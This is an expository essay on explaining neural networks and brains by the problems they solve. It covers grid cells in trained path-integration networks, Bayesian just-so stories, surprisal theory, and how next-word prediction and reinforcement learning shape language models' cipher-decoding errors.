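Almost any behaviour is optimal for some learner. A network that always predicts heads is optimal if its goal penalises every other computation heavily enough. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes resource-rational analysis, which includes a penalty for computation in the goal that a person or machine pursues. If theorists may set that penalty after seeing the behaviour, no behaviour could refute their explanation. This would be like defending GPT-2's later-year circuit by narrowing the domain to exclude the failures.

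The source of the limits matters. Attention weights are never negative, which anyone can check without running a network, and Piotrowski and colleagues used this limit to make a prediction that could have failed. The limits in Wurgaft and colleagues' theory are less secure. Compressed file size is an independent measure of complexity, but they fitted the number β, which converts size into a penalty, to the behaviour they wanted to explain.

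Still, three numbers can't fit any possible result across 11 training runs. And β wasn't arbitrary, since it fell smoothly as the networks' MLPs got wider. Someone could use that trend for a stricter test by fitting β on narrow networks, extrapolating it to a wider one, and predicting, before training the wider network, when it will start to memorise.

Researchers who study people can also check that a theory's predictions don't depend on one narrow setting of the learner's resource limits. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) compares people with simulated learners whose memory and computing power are limited. It runs the simulations over a range of limits, rather than fitting the limits to the participants, and tests whether the main predictions hold throughout.

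However, a limit can be testable without explaining why the function is the right one. Networks' preference for simple solutions is a fact about how they learn, and calling it a prior makes the result optimal almost by definition. The theory that explains visual illusions by a prior for slow motion had the same problem.

In the regression experiments, the preference for simplicity was useful because the new tasks came from the same bell curve as the training tasks. If the network were tested only on its training tasks, the same preference would make its predictions worse. The network itself would be the same in both cases, so whether ridge regression is the right function depends on the tasks the network will be given.

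## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

Researchers choose the problem a network is trained to solve, but neuroscientists can't choose the brain's problem, and recording when a cell fires doesn't reveal what the cell is for. To find out, some have trained a network on a problem they think the brain solves. If the network develops units that resemble the brain's cells, they infer that the brain has those cells because they are a good solution to the same problem.

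The most disputed example concerns grid cells, neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex of mammals. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor the animal is exploring. Place cells, in the nearby hippocampus, each fire at only one or a few seemingly random places. Grid cells are grouped into modules, within which the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are offset from one another. A rat has only a handful of modules, each with its own spacing.

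Neuroscientists usually connect grid cells with path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own movements. In Nautilus' *Artificial Neural Nets Grow Brainlike Navigation Cells*, the neuroscientist Caswell Barry describes it as "updating your belief about where you are based on how you're moving". It allows a foraging rodent to return home in a roughly straight line without landmarks, as Burak and Fiete explain in *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008). The function is easy to specify. It takes a starting position and a series of velocities, and returns the current position:

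$$x_T = x_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t\,\Delta t$$

### Why a repeating pattern might help

In a corridor 60 paces long, an animal whose cells each fire at only one place needs 60 cells to distinguish every pace. Three modules whose cells repeat every 3, 4 and 5 paces need only 12 cells, and the combination of active cells differs at every pace. A step forward always activates the next cell in each module, so one rule works along the whole corridor. Cells that fired at scattered places could also produce 60 different combinations, but the animal would have to learn which combination follows each one.

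Papadimitriou proved a similar result in *On the optimality of grid cells* (2016) without training any networks. In one dimension, with a standard kind of noise, cells that fire in regular waves are the most sensitive to small displacements. In two dimensions, with further assumptions, the best pattern is a product of two waves, which forms a grid but not necessarily a triangular one.

These reasons, like the one for Claude's curved character count, explain the choice of representation, since a brain with one cell for every place would compute the same function. But the argument from trained networks infers the function from the representation. If grids are useful for path integration and little else, finding them in a brain is good evidence that the brain integrates paths. For networks to support this inference, those trained on path integration should usually develop grids, and those trained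 on other problems usually shouldn't.

### How a network gets hexagons

In 2018, two groups reported grid-like firing in trained networks. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each step, to compute coordinates from velocity. Some units fired in grids, though these were often square. Banino and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that grid-like representations emerge "in a generic network trained to path integrate". They trained their network to predict the activity of simulated place cells.

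Sorscher, Mel and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) and developed it further in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). They found that the most grid-like units in Banino and colleagues' network looked no more like grids than smoothed random noise did. A simpler recurrent network produced regular hexagonal grids once they prevented its units from having negative activity and gave its target place cells an inhibitory surround, meaning that each cell was active at its centre and suppressed in a ring around it.

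Their theory concerns the last step, from the network's internal units to the place cells. If P contains every place cell's activity at every position, the best pattern g for a single internal unit is the one that reconstructs P most accurately:

$$\min_g \;\lVert P - g\,g^\top P\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } g^\top g = 1$$

The solution depends on how similar the place-cell code is at each pair of positions. If this similarity depends only on the displacement between them, the best patterns are waves, at whatever frequency carries the most power. Suppose each target place cell is a narrow bump of height A₁ and width σ₁, minus a wide bump of height A₂ and width σ₂. The power at frequency k is then proportional to:

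$$\left(A_1\sigma_1^2\, e^{-\sigma_1^2k^2/2} - A_2\sigma_2^2\, e^{-\sigma_2^2k^2/2}\right)^2$$

Without the wide bump, the power is greatest at k = 0, which corresponds to uniform activity. If both bumps have the same volume, they cancel at k = 0, and the power is greatest on a ring of frequencies. The favoured patterns are then waves of a single wavelength, running in any direction.

Adding two of these waves at right angles makes a square grid, and adding three waves 60 degrees apart makes a triangular one. The sum of two waves ranges from −2 to 2, while the sum of three ranges from −1.5 to 3. Preventing activity from falling below zero therefore removes less of the triangular pattern, which is one way to see why this restriction favours triangular grids.

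### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how often networks trained on path integration develop grid cells. They simulated an animal moving around a square arena 2.2 metres wide, and trained more than 11,000 networks to compute its position from its velocity. They varied the type of network, the training method and, most importantly, the format of the network's output. Some networks had to output coordinates, while others had to reproduce place-cell responses of various shapes.

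Schaeffer and colleagues counted a network as successful if its average error was below 10 centimetres. They also measured how closely each unit's firing map matched itself when rotated by 60 degrees, and counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored high enough. They mostly searched settings close to those that had produced grids in earlier papers, which favoured the original claim. Most networks learned to integrate paths, but few developed grids.

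Networks trained to output coordinates didn't develop grid cells, and neither did those trained with plain bell-shaped place cells as targets. The grids depended on a detail of the inhibitory surround. The earlier papers described subtracting one bump from another of the same height, but their code used a "difference of softmaxes", which gives the two bumps the same total. By the formula above, power is greatest at k = 0 when the bumps have equal heights, but is zero there when they have equal totals. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the targets that the papers described, no grids appeared.

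The researchers then densely searched related targets for which the theory predicted grids. Only one of 1,086 runs scored better than networks trained on the softmax targets, and two repeats of that run with different random starting points did poorly.

The softmax targets also differ from real place cells, which lack the inhibitory surround, have fields of varying size and often fire in several places. When the targets varied in size and number of fields, the networks tracked position just as well but developed no grids. Even the networks that did develop grids had only one module, and its spacing depended on the width the programmer had chosen for the targets.

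### The reply and the answer to it

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that these results fitted their theory, since hexagonal grids appeared where it predicted them and not elsewhere.

That defends the theory but doesn't show that path integration is the reason for the grids. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, pointed out that the equations describe the targets and contain nothing about movement. Sorscher and colleagues had already obtained hexagonal grids from a network that received no velocities and so couldn't integrate paths. The original inference therefore fails in both directions, because most networks that integrate paths have no grids and some develop grids without integrating paths.

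The theory's predictions were also less accurate than the reply suggested. Schaeffer and colleagues found square grids alongside hexagonal ones in networks whose activity couldn't be negative, although according to the theory this restriction should favour hexagons. The reply showed that grids persisted when the target width varied from 11 to 13 centimetres, but they often disappeared when it varied from 8 to 20. Sorscher and colleagues also released code that produced square grids from bell-shaped targets. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off, those grids disappeared but the network still integrated paths well.

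They accuse the 2023 paper of leaving the special targets out of its highlights, summary and introduction. This is a little unfair, because the short description on its first page calls "center-surround outputs" essential. But the summary still attributes the grids to path integration under "simple biologically plausible constraints", which is hard to accept as a description of these targets. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, conclude that the brain's grid cells probably have a different origin.

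Sorscher and colleagues had criticised older models for a similar fault. Modellers had wired those networks by hand to form grids, so the models couldn't show that grids were the best solution to any problem. Training was supposed to avoid this, but the choice of training targets built the grids in again.

### What path integration does explain

Path integration may still be the right explanation for grid cells, because a hexagonal lattice is only one of their properties. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a review of the dispute, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) base this argument on how cells are arranged within a module. Networks that only have to encode position can develop hexagonal grids, but different units' grids tend to differ in orientation by 30 degrees, which isn't seen in recordings from animals. When the networks also have to path-integrate, the grids align.

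There is a good reason for this. Grids with a common spacing and orientation are wasteful if the goal is only to encode position, because two places that look the same to one cell look the same to the whole module. But they make it possible to update every position in the same way. Dorrell and Whittington's own model requires this directly:

$$g(x + \Delta x) = W(\Delta x)\,g(x) \quad \text{for every position } x$$

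Here g(x) is the activity at position x, and W is a set of connection weights that depends on the step but not on the place where the animal takes it. The review reports which code is best with and without this requirement, when cells are scarce and their activity can't be negative:

| What the code has to do | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Keep separating places, even those already far apart in the code | Place cells | One grid module |
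| Separate only places that the code still confuses | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several grid modules |

This is much better evidence than a network that happens to develop grid cells, because it shows what changes when path integration is removed. It also shows that path integration isn't sufficient. When there are many cells, place cells are best in every case, and only the second kind of goal gives several modules. Dorrell and Whittington know of just two models in which several modules emerge as the best solution, and both use a goal that Dorrell and colleagues devised. Other constraints can produce a single module, such as the requirement in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) that equal steps in space produce equal changes in activity.

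Some trained networks also use their grids for something other than path integration. In standard recurrent networks with grids, units that fire in parallel bands perform the path integration, and the network can track its position without the grid units. Chu and colleagues (2025) explain that these networks split path integration into two one-dimensional problems, then build grids from the bands because the training objective rewards grids. Rats seem to track their position differently. They have cells that respond to both grid position and direction of movement, and the connections between these cells and ordinary grid cells look suited to shifting the grid activity as the animal moves. No model trained on path integration has yet reproduced that arrangement.

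Experiments on animals provide some separate support. Mice that lack a certain receptor in and around this region have disrupted grid cells and are worse at path integration, but their other cells that respond to location still work. Reviewers objected that such results have other explanations, and Dorrell and Whittington agreed to tone down their account of the evidence.

### Just-so stories

The grid-cell dispute resembles an older one about Bayesian theories of the mind. Critics call such theories just-so stories, after Kipling's tales of how animals got their features, because a theorist can invent a reason to fit whatever people do. Matt Jones and Bradley Love complained in 2011 that Bayesian theorists seldom measured the environment they said the mind was adapted to, and paid too little attention to mechanisms. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in 2012 that theorists could adjust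 the prior, the assumed noise and the goal until almost any behaviour looked optimal, and that simpler theories often predicted the data equally well.

Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied in the same year that Bowers and Davis had confused a framework with the models built in it. An experiment can show that a particular model is wrong, but it can't refute Bayesian statistics any more than it can refute a programming language. They also denied that using such models requires believing that people are optimal. This is a fair defence of the framework, but each model still needs assumptions chosen independently of the data it is meant to explain. The prior favouring slow motion lacked such independent support until researchers began to measure how things move.

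Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, shows how complete the freedom can be. Surprisal theory holds that the difficulty d of reading a word depends on its probability q in context:

$$d(\text{word}) = -a\log q(\text{word}) + b(\text{context})$$

For any set of difficulties, there is a language model whose surprisals differ from them only by a baseline b. It gives each word a probability proportional to e⁻ᵈ, where d is the word's difficulty. If three possible next words have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and each word's surprisal is 0.59 less than its difficulty. If the difficulties were 3, 2 and 1, another model would fit them just as well. Each context needs its own baseline, so a theory with one fixed baseline would be harder to defend this way.

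Cotterell compares this with the slogan "survival of the fittest", which is empty if the fittest are by definition those that survive. Biologists avoided the problem by treating fitness as a tendency that depends on an organism's body and surroundings, which they can study before counting its offspring. Surprisal theory likewise needs a language model that researchers choose without looking at reading times.

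According to Cotterell, psycholinguists implicitly made such a choice for two decades by using the model that best predicted ordinary text. This made the theory testable, since better models of text should then be better at predicting reading times. They were, up to a point, but the largest models were worse at it. Cotterell concludes that the choice should rest on independent facts about readers, such as the limits of their memory.

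### Because it is optimal

The philosopher David Danks argued that showing a behaviour to be optimal doesn't explain it unless there is evidence that the system behaves that way because doing so is optimal. The behaviour could match the best solution by coincidence, or because the system had no alternative. Explaining a shortcut by showing that it is good enough requires the same kind of evidence.

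The vision scientist Barton Anderson argues that the missing evidence is historical. To say what a visual ability is for, a theorist has to reconstruct what natural selection favoured. Without that history, the theorist can't distinguish the abilities that selection shaped from their by-products, and a Bayesian model can make either look rational. The noise a heart makes, for example, is a by-product of pumping blood, but a theorist could probably find some purpose for which it is ideal.

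Most of that history is lost for a brain, but for a network researchers have the training data, the goal and often copies of the network from throughout training. This history shows what training rewarded in the network as a whole, but it doesn't establish what each part is for. In Chu and colleagues' analysis, the grid units arose in networks trained to integrate paths, yet they were by-products as far as path integration was concerned.

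Another advantage of networks is that researchers can change the problem and train them again. If a network does something because it suits the problem, it should do something else when the problem changes. Nancy Kanwisher, Meenakshi Khosla and Katharina Dobs recommend using trained networks this way to ask why brains work as they do. People, for instance, are unusually bad at recognising upside-down faces. Networks trained to recognise faces have the same weakness, while networks trained on objects in general don't. Training on upside-down faces reverses the effect, and networks trained to tell cars apart are worse at upside-down cars than upright ones. The weakness therefore seems to come from learning to tell apart similar things that are nearly always the same way up.

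Rideaux and Welchman used the same method when they reversed the relation between speed and contrast, as did Raventós and colleagues when they varied the number of regression tasks. For grid cells, retraining has undermined the claim that path integration explains why the lattices are hexagonal, but supported the claim that it helps to explain why they line up.

### What retraining can't settle

The result of retraining depends on whether the training targets count as part of the problem. A defender of Sorscher and colleagues could argue that they do, because an animal has to drive its place cells as well as know where it is. That is reasonable in principle, but it requires the targets to resemble the animal's place cells.

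An explanation of why grid cells appear also implies that some changes to the network shouldn't matter. If they appear because they help with path integration, reducing dropout shouldn't remove them when the network still integrates paths equally well. Researchers who vary only the feature they used to explain the grid cells will miss any incidental choice that matters just as much.

A reviewer of Dorrell and Whittington's work made a related objection, that modellers who adjust a network until it produces grids can't also treat the grids as evidence of what grid cells are for. Dorrell and Whittington replied that nearly every theory has adjustable settings, and that a theory which works only in a narrow range may still be correct in that range. This is true, but someone still has to check that the brain is in that range. The theory gets better support from its prediction that successive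 modules differ slightly in orientation, which matches recordings from animals.

If a trained network doesn't develop grid cells, that doesn't refute a proposed reason why brains have them. Schaeffer and colleagues note that one problem can have many good solutions, and several problems can share a solution. A brain has to limit its use of energy and cells, and evolution and learning may reach a solution that a network's training misses. So retraining can establish why a network has a property, but applying that explanation to a brain also requires assuming that both are under similar constraints.

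Explaining a language model doesn't require that assumption, but retraining a large one is expensive, and a smaller substitute may learn something different. Retraining is practical for small models. One possible reason GPT-2 avoids the subject's name is that English speakers say "himself" when John gives something to John. To test this, researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with every "himself" and "herself" replaced by the person's name. If the reason is right, the second model should assign a much higher probability to John giving the drink to John. If the two models hardly differ, a more likely reason is that people seldom write about anyone giving things to themselves.

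## Next-word prediction as the problem a whole language model solves

Some researchers treat text prediction as the problem and the whole model as the system that solves it. They don't have to show that one small part of predicting text is a problem of its own, as someone explaining a circuit does. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with text prediction because people wrote the training objective and understand it well, much better than they understand the trained network.

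The objective is easy to state. In a given context, the model assigns probabilities q to the possible next tokens, and its loss is −log q for the token that actually comes next. If the true probabilities are p, the expected loss is:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(x)] = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

H(p) is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can reduce. D measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match. The right function must therefore return the true probabilities for every context that occurs in the text, but this argument doesn't cover contexts that never occur.

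Nobody can write out the lookup table, however. Researchers could calculate p for the small processes they wrote themselves, but most long passages on the web occur only once, so counting what follows them doesn't give a usable estimate of p.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, explain why such a short objective can produce such a complicated network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Most of the information in those weights comes from the world. People know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, which they couldn't work out from a short theory. Lillicrap and Kording conclude, without using Marr's terms, that for now scientists understand networks best through their objectives, learning rules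 and architectures.

### Disagreements about levels

*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) uses Marr's terms and identifies the computational level with a system's goal. One of its examples is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. DQN's goal is to choose the actions that earn the most reward. Its algorithm is Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and its neural network is part of the implementation level.

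Separating the goal from the network helps clarify a common complaint, that DQN doesn't really know what a ball or a paddle is. The complaint could be about the goal, which rewards points rather than knowledge of objects, or about the network, which may represent objects badly. Someone who wants to fix the problem needs to know which of the two is responsible.

Q-learning describes how a network learns, not how the trained network chooses a move. Language models need the same distinction, because the training procedure has to find weights that give a low loss, while the trained network has to turn a context into probabilities. People call both problems "next-word prediction", so they are easy to confuse. A badly trained model has the same objective as a good one, so we can't tell from the objective alone which function a trained model computes.

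Researchers also disagree about which level a given fact belongs to. Hamrick and Mohamed put DQN's image-processing network at the implementation level, but put the same kind of network at the algorithmic level when they analyse image processing by itself. Ku and colleagues put induction heads at the implementation level, although induction is usually described as a procedure for finding an earlier match. Hamrick and Mohamed expect readers to dispute their choices and think the disputes reveal hidden assumptions. The disputes can do this only if people give reasons for their choices. Anyone who calls a claim computational should specify which system it concerns and why the evidence bears on that system's problem.

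### Predicting errors from the training problem

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the training objective to predict where language models would fail. That objective, autoregression, is the prediction of each token from the ones before it. They compare this approach with explaining an animal's abilities by the problems it evolved to solve. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, store thousands of seeds each year and have better spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on stored seeds.

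Following the psychologist John Anderson, McCoy and colleagues define a problem by a goal, an environment and the limits on the system's computation. For a language model, the goal is next-word prediction, the environment is internet text, and the limits come from the transformer architecture. They predicted that models would be more accurate when the right answer is a probable piece of text and when the task is common on the internet. They expected the probability of the input to have a smaller effect.

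"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks expected to be hard for a text predictor, such as reversing a list of words. The best-known test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People often use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers in online forums. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of rot-13 messages correctly when the answers were ordinary news sentences, but only 13 per cent when they were jumbles of unlikely words.

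The choice of shift mattered even more. On ordinary sentences, GPT-4 was right 82 per cent of the time with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3 (the one Julius Caesar used), and at least 50 per cent with a shift of 13 (rot-13). With every other shift it was right less than 3 per cent of the time, including 2 per cent with a shift of 2. A person who can count one or three letters back can also count two, so the difficulty of the procedure doesn't explain these results.

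GPT-4 put 80 per cent of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, which web pages mention about 150 times less often. Reversing an order isn't always harder. Web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often for numbers, and GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on ascending order and 80 per cent on descending.

Models didn't always do better on more common shifts. Rot-13 was by far the most common shift in the sample of web text, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from their sample. In a later version of the paper, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to five models. Claude 3 handled some rare shifts well, though it too did especially well on rot-13.

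### When the likelier word is wrong

The prediction about probable answers comes from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\;P(\text{output})$$

In a shift cipher with a known shift, only one message could have produced the coded text. The probability of the coded text given any other message is zero, so how probable the message is as text shouldn't matter. But a model that decodes imperfectly will assign some probability to several messages, and it will then tend to output the one that is more probable as text.

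One of the test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and GPT-4 changed the last word to "own". In rot-13, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja". Suppose the model's reading of the letters favours "owl" by 3 to 1, but "own" is 10 times as probable as "owl" at the end of that sentence. The odds are then:

$$\frac{P(\text{owl})}{P(\text{own})} = \frac{3}{1} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{3}{10}$$

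The model should therefore give "own" a probability of 77 per cent, even though the letters favour "owl". If the message had ended in "own" and the letters had favoured it by 3 to 1, the odds would have been 30 to 1 for "own". A model with the same skill at reading letters in both cases therefore gets "owl" wrong and "own" right with confidence. Greater skill would correct the mistake, because letters favouring "owl" by 30 to 1 would make the overall odds 3 to 1 for "owl". Common tasks should also be easier because practice improves the evidence.

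McCoy and colleagues place their analysis at Marr's computational level. They expect language models to behave like a system that calculates these two factors separately, but they do not claim that the models do so.

The analysis predicts particular mistakes as well as how often they occur. When McCoy and colleagues changed one word of an ordinary sentence to an unlikely word with similar spelling, both models wrote the usual word more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 turned "otters" into "others". If a model can hardly decode a cipher, the encoded message gives it little evidence for one output over another, so it should produce the most familiar text. Given one message encoded with a shift of 10, GPT-4 produced the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

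Other mistakes are harder to explain by the general probability of a sentence. In one message with a shift of 2, GPT-4 wrote "decryption" where the answer was "decision", though "decision" is a much more common word. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which had mentioned ciphers. A text predictor might well make this mistake, since words about codes are more common on pages about codes. But if the prior can depend on anything in the prompt, a theorist can more easily choose one that fits the model's output after seeing it.

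### Which problem the errors fit

If the problem is decoding, "bjy" can only mean "owl", so errors like "own" don't meet the requirement that errors occur where the problem is ambiguous. But "own" looks like a sensible guess if the problem is predicting text, because many more sentences end with "own" than with "owl". Whether the errors meet the requirement therefore depends on which problem the researcher ascribes to the model.

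Text prediction doesn't fully justify the error. Web pages that show a coded message and then its solution nearly always give the exact solution, so an ideal predictor of web text would learn to decode rot-13 perfectly. The model's uncertainty between "owl" and "own" comes from its own processing, since the letters it receives are perfectly clear, unlike the eye's noisy measurements in the theory of motion illusions.

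McCoy and colleagues can answer that their definition of the problem includes the network's limits. Like other appeals to a learner's limits, this explains little if the only evidence for the limits is the model's errors. The direction of the errors is stronger evidence, because imperfect decoding alone wouldn't turn "otters" into "others" more often than the reverse.

Whether a probability judgment counts as a mistake also depends on which problem the model is solving. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1, but GPT-4's estimates often break rules of this kind. That is a mistake if its problem is to reason about probability. Ku and colleagues note that people's estimates break the rules in similar ways, so a model whose problem is to predict what people write should perhaps break them too. This reasoning doesn't excuse every failure. When researchers asked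 language models to predict how people choose between gambles, the predicted choices were much more rational than the ones people make.

A model's errors can also help show which problem it solves, as long as we derive predictions from each candidate problem before the test. If GPT-4 were simply decoding shift ciphers, it shouldn't matter whether the message makes sense, and a shift of 2 shouldn't be much harder than a shift of 3. The results clearly favour text prediction over decoding.

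These errors may not be specific to next-word prediction, however. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour high-probability text, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks. A model trained to fill in missing words could therefore make the same errors. Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* describes how hard it has been to test which of several proposed functions, if any, a real neural circuit performs.

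### Training for right answers

Most language models are trained further after they learn to predict text. McCoy and colleagues left this later training out of their original analysis because it is much shorter than the first phase. That was a reasonable place to start, but even short training can have a large effect on what a model does.

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early test. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to work through problems in a hidden chain of thought. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 decoded 92 per cent of the most probable messages and 47 per cent of the least probable. Both figures are much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is about the same size as GPT-4's.

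The advantage of common tasks was much smaller for o1. It decoded a shift of 12 about as well as rot-13 when the sentences were highly probable, but rot-13 was easier when they were less probable. o1 formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or second letters of words, but used far more tokens on second letters, which people rarely use to make acronyms.

The model also used more tokens when the answer was improbable. McCoy and colleagues take this as further evidence of difficulty, but the model could also have been checking its answer. Someone who decodes a message and gets "a bridge of their owl" has good reason to check it, because an odd result usually means a mistake. Extra checking would make sense whether the problem was decoding or predicting text.

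Reinforcement learning changes which function is right. If training rewarded only correct answers, a model that always decoded exactly would be ideal, and any preference for probable text that caused mistakes would be a defect. But developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In a standard version of this objective, the best probability for an answer y is:

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

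Here π₀ is the original model's probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Take the message about the owl, where the original odds were 3 to 10 against the right word, and give a reward of 1 for "owl" and 0 for "own":

| Penalty (β) | Factor in favour of "owl" | New odds, "owl" to "own" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 6,608 to 1 |

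The ideal model still prefers the wrong word under the strongest penalty but almost never chooses it under the weakest. OpenAI hasn't published exactly how o1 works, so outsiders can't tell whether its remaining preference for probable text is part of the best solution to its training problem or a failure to reach that solution.

The preference could be useful even without a penalty. If nearly all the ciphers in training decode to sensible sentences, a model that is unsure of a letter will earn more reward by choosing the sensible reading. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on ciphers with ordinary answers and another on ciphers with jumbled answers. If the rewarded problems maintain the preference, it should largely disappear in the second copy. If it remains, next-word prediction is the more likely source.

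McCoy and colleagues conclude that a complete analysis must consider every kind of optimisation that shaped a system. This is true, but combining several objectives into one problem would make it hard to say which answers are right. It seems better to take the standard of correctness from the later training and use the earlier training to explain why the model falls short of it. McCoy and colleagues' comparison with the human back suggests this. The back evolved for life on four legs, which helps explain back pain, but walking on all fours is not what a human back is for now.

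Even with this division, some abilities that reinforcement learning rewards may already exist before it begins. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) studied reasoning in base models, which have had only the first phase of training. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of an answer nearly doubled accuracy. It also shifted the model's internal activity towards the activity that written-out reasoning in the training data produces. Inserting the word at the start of the third or a later paragraph caused only a brief shift and lowered accuracy below its usual level.

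A text predictor could behave this way if "Okay" often introduces worked solutions in its training text. Later training might partly teach a model to treat every question as the start of such a document. In that case, next-word prediction would explain why the model can reason this way, and the reward used in later training would explain why it does so without a cue.

### Codes without a key

The shift-cipher tests told the models which shift to use. Without that information, decoding is ambiguous. For example, the coded word "bunny" could be "sleep" shifted by 9 letters. To choose a shift, a codebreaker has to judge which message a person would be likely to write.

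Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families random strings of letters and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the 26 possible alphabet shifts, including no shift. No shift made the strings readable, so the strings gave no reason to prefer one over another. The models still assigned clearly higher probabilities to some shifts than to others, and the favored shifts differed between models.

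These preferences aren't necessarily errors, because a good predictor of web text should favour rot-13, the most common shift, before it sees any evidence. An even spread would be right only if the problem were to name a shift chosen at random. But if web text were the whole explanation, models trained on similar text should have similar preferences, so the differences between them probably have other causes too. The experiment measured only preferences, so it doesn't show how well the models decode real messages.

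Newer models can break much harder codes. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes how the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter was two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, and the model took six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October 2026 that people had used AI to crack most of them since mid-September.

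McCoy and colleagues claimed that some messages would be harder for language models to decode than others, not that the models couldn't decode ciphers. The historical ciphers are a poor test of that claim because their keys were unknown and the letters were sensible messages. Good codebreaking relies partly on favoring plausible language, so the preference that made GPT-4 write "own" instead of "owl" was an advantage here.

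A fair test of current models would give them the key, include unlikely words in the messages, and make the messages long enough to cause some mistakes. It would also have to stop the models from running code. A program that shifts letters isn't affected by what the letters spell, and a model that uses one is part of a larger system that makes different errors.

### Whether the objective is too general

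Critics can object that next-word prediction explains too little because it is compatible with any ability that helps to predict text. It doesn't by itself explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters or why GPT-2 can predict text in which a war ends before it starts. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, which concerns learning in the brain, warns that too simple an objective may leave out many of the functions a system has to perform. Early theories of the senses showed how neurons could find the main patterns of variation in sensory input by changing their connections, but the senses do much more than that.

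We can derive specific predictions from the objective when we combine it with facts about the data, though the objection is right about the objective taken alone. For example, forums use rot-13, so a text predictor should be unusually good at it. Similarly, a text predictor should learn where lines end because this helps it predict wrapped text. Explaining one ability requires only the facts about the data that bear on it, even though Lillicrap and Kording are probably right that nobody can summarise all the data.

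The whole model's objective can also explain why the model solves a smaller problem. Predicting newlines is useful, for example, because the model has to predict every token. Hamrick and Mohamed treat DQN similarly, since its image-processing network has its own goal, which can be compared with the network's role in the larger program.

Another reply is that a narrow objective can produce general methods. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites grokking, in which a network that has memorised answers suddenly learns a general procedure. This is some evidence against the idea that prediction leads only to memorising. But the clearest examples are small networks trained on problems like modular addition, so they don't show which general methods a model will learn from ordinary text.

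*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem more specifically. Much of the training text comes from people using symbolic systems such as grammar, logic and programming languages. Griffiths and colleagues propose that these systems describe the problem at the computational level, while neural networks show how a mind or machine approximates the solution at the algorithmic level.

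They treat the shifting rule as the right function for a shift cipher, and writing "own" for "owl" as a fault in the model's approximation of it. *Embers of Autoregression* treats the same mistake as a consequence of the problem the model solves, which is predicting the next word. Griffiths and McCoy helped to write both papers, and the two descriptions can be reconciled if they answer different questions. The shifting rule determines whether a decoded message is correct, and the statistics of text help to predict and explain the model's mistakes.

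## False statements predicted from gaps in the training text

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as Kalai was born in autumn.

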